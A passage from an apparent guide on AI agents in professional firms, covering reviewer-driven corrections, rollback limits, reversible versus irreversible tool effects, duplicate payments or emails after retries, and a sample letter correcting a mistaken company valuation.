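Letting the reviewer replace the remaining work could help. On 20 tasks involving files, agents completed 15 or 16 when the reviewer was a reasoning model, compared with 13 when the reviewer could change nothing. They completed between 10 and 13 with a faster reviewer that did not reason at length.

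In two failed runs of a task that involved sorting files into folders by date, the reviewer kept replacing programs that would have worked. Ning and colleagues ran each replacement without further changes and found that 49 of 71 would have met the goal in the first run, and 46 of 62 in the second.

Agents sometimes need to revise their first correction. When the researchers applied a rule of always keeping the first correction to 23 runs in which the reviewer had replaced some of the work, the number of successes fell from 14 to 11. In the three lost runs, later reviews had completed a repair that was inadequate at first. Protecting each change for the next five tool calls reduced the text the models wrote by 19.4%, but agents completed 13 of 20 tasks instead of 14.

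A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance what counts as a finished correction, though the study did not test this. For the building gain, the agent could work until it has a new valuation based on earnings that agree with the accounts, and the accountant would then review it. She would interrupt earlier only for new evidence, such as a second building sale, and not because of another model's suggestion to lay out the adjustments differently.

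### What the firm can restore and what it can only compensate for

*UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The same classes are useful for professional work:

| Class | Examples | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Project files, drafts, the extraction table | Restore an earlier version |
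| Compensatable | Payments, filings, emails containing a wrong figure | Request a refund, file an amendment, send a correction |
| Irreversible | Confidential information that the wrong person has read | Limit the harm and tell those affected |

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, and it can fail. A supplier may refuse to return a payment, and a corrected email may not reach everyone who received a forwarded copy of the first. AgentRewind can't undo a payment or a sent email, because it restores only the files in the agent's working folder.

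Rollback can even make outside effects worse. Suppose the agent emailed the target company at step 9 to ask about its costs. If the firm then rolls the agent back to step 3, the agent's context no longer contains the email, and it may send the question again in different words. If it had made a payment, it could likewise pay twice. The harness therefore has to keep a list of completed outside actions that rollbacks don't erase, and check each new action against it.

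A similar problem occurs when an agent sends a request and receives no confirmation. The request may have succeeded even though the reply was lost. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents in *UndoBench* that tried again duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. The paper also cites *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by Li (2026), in which the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request had an identifier that let the receiving system recognise a repeat. The identifier must stay the same when the agent rewrites the request. If the receiving system doesn't support identifiers, someone should check whether the payment or filing went through before the agent tries again.

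Delaying an outside action is easier than compensating for it. The harness can hold emails, filings and payments in a queue until after the relevant checkpoint. At step 16, the due-diligence report is still inside the firm, so the correction may involve nobody outside it. But the partner should ask whether anyone has mentioned the 57.6 million to the buyer, because restoring the spreadsheet won't correct a figure that someone gave over the phone.

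If the buyer already has the report, the firm should check the whole corrected version before sending it, because the first correction often failed in the law and consulting cases. The covering letter could read: "Our valuation of 57.6 million was wrong because we counted a 1.2 million gain from a building sale as recurring profit. The correct figure is 48 million. We also withdraw our statement that profits grew because trading improved. Please tell us who else has received the report and whether you have used the figure in an offer."
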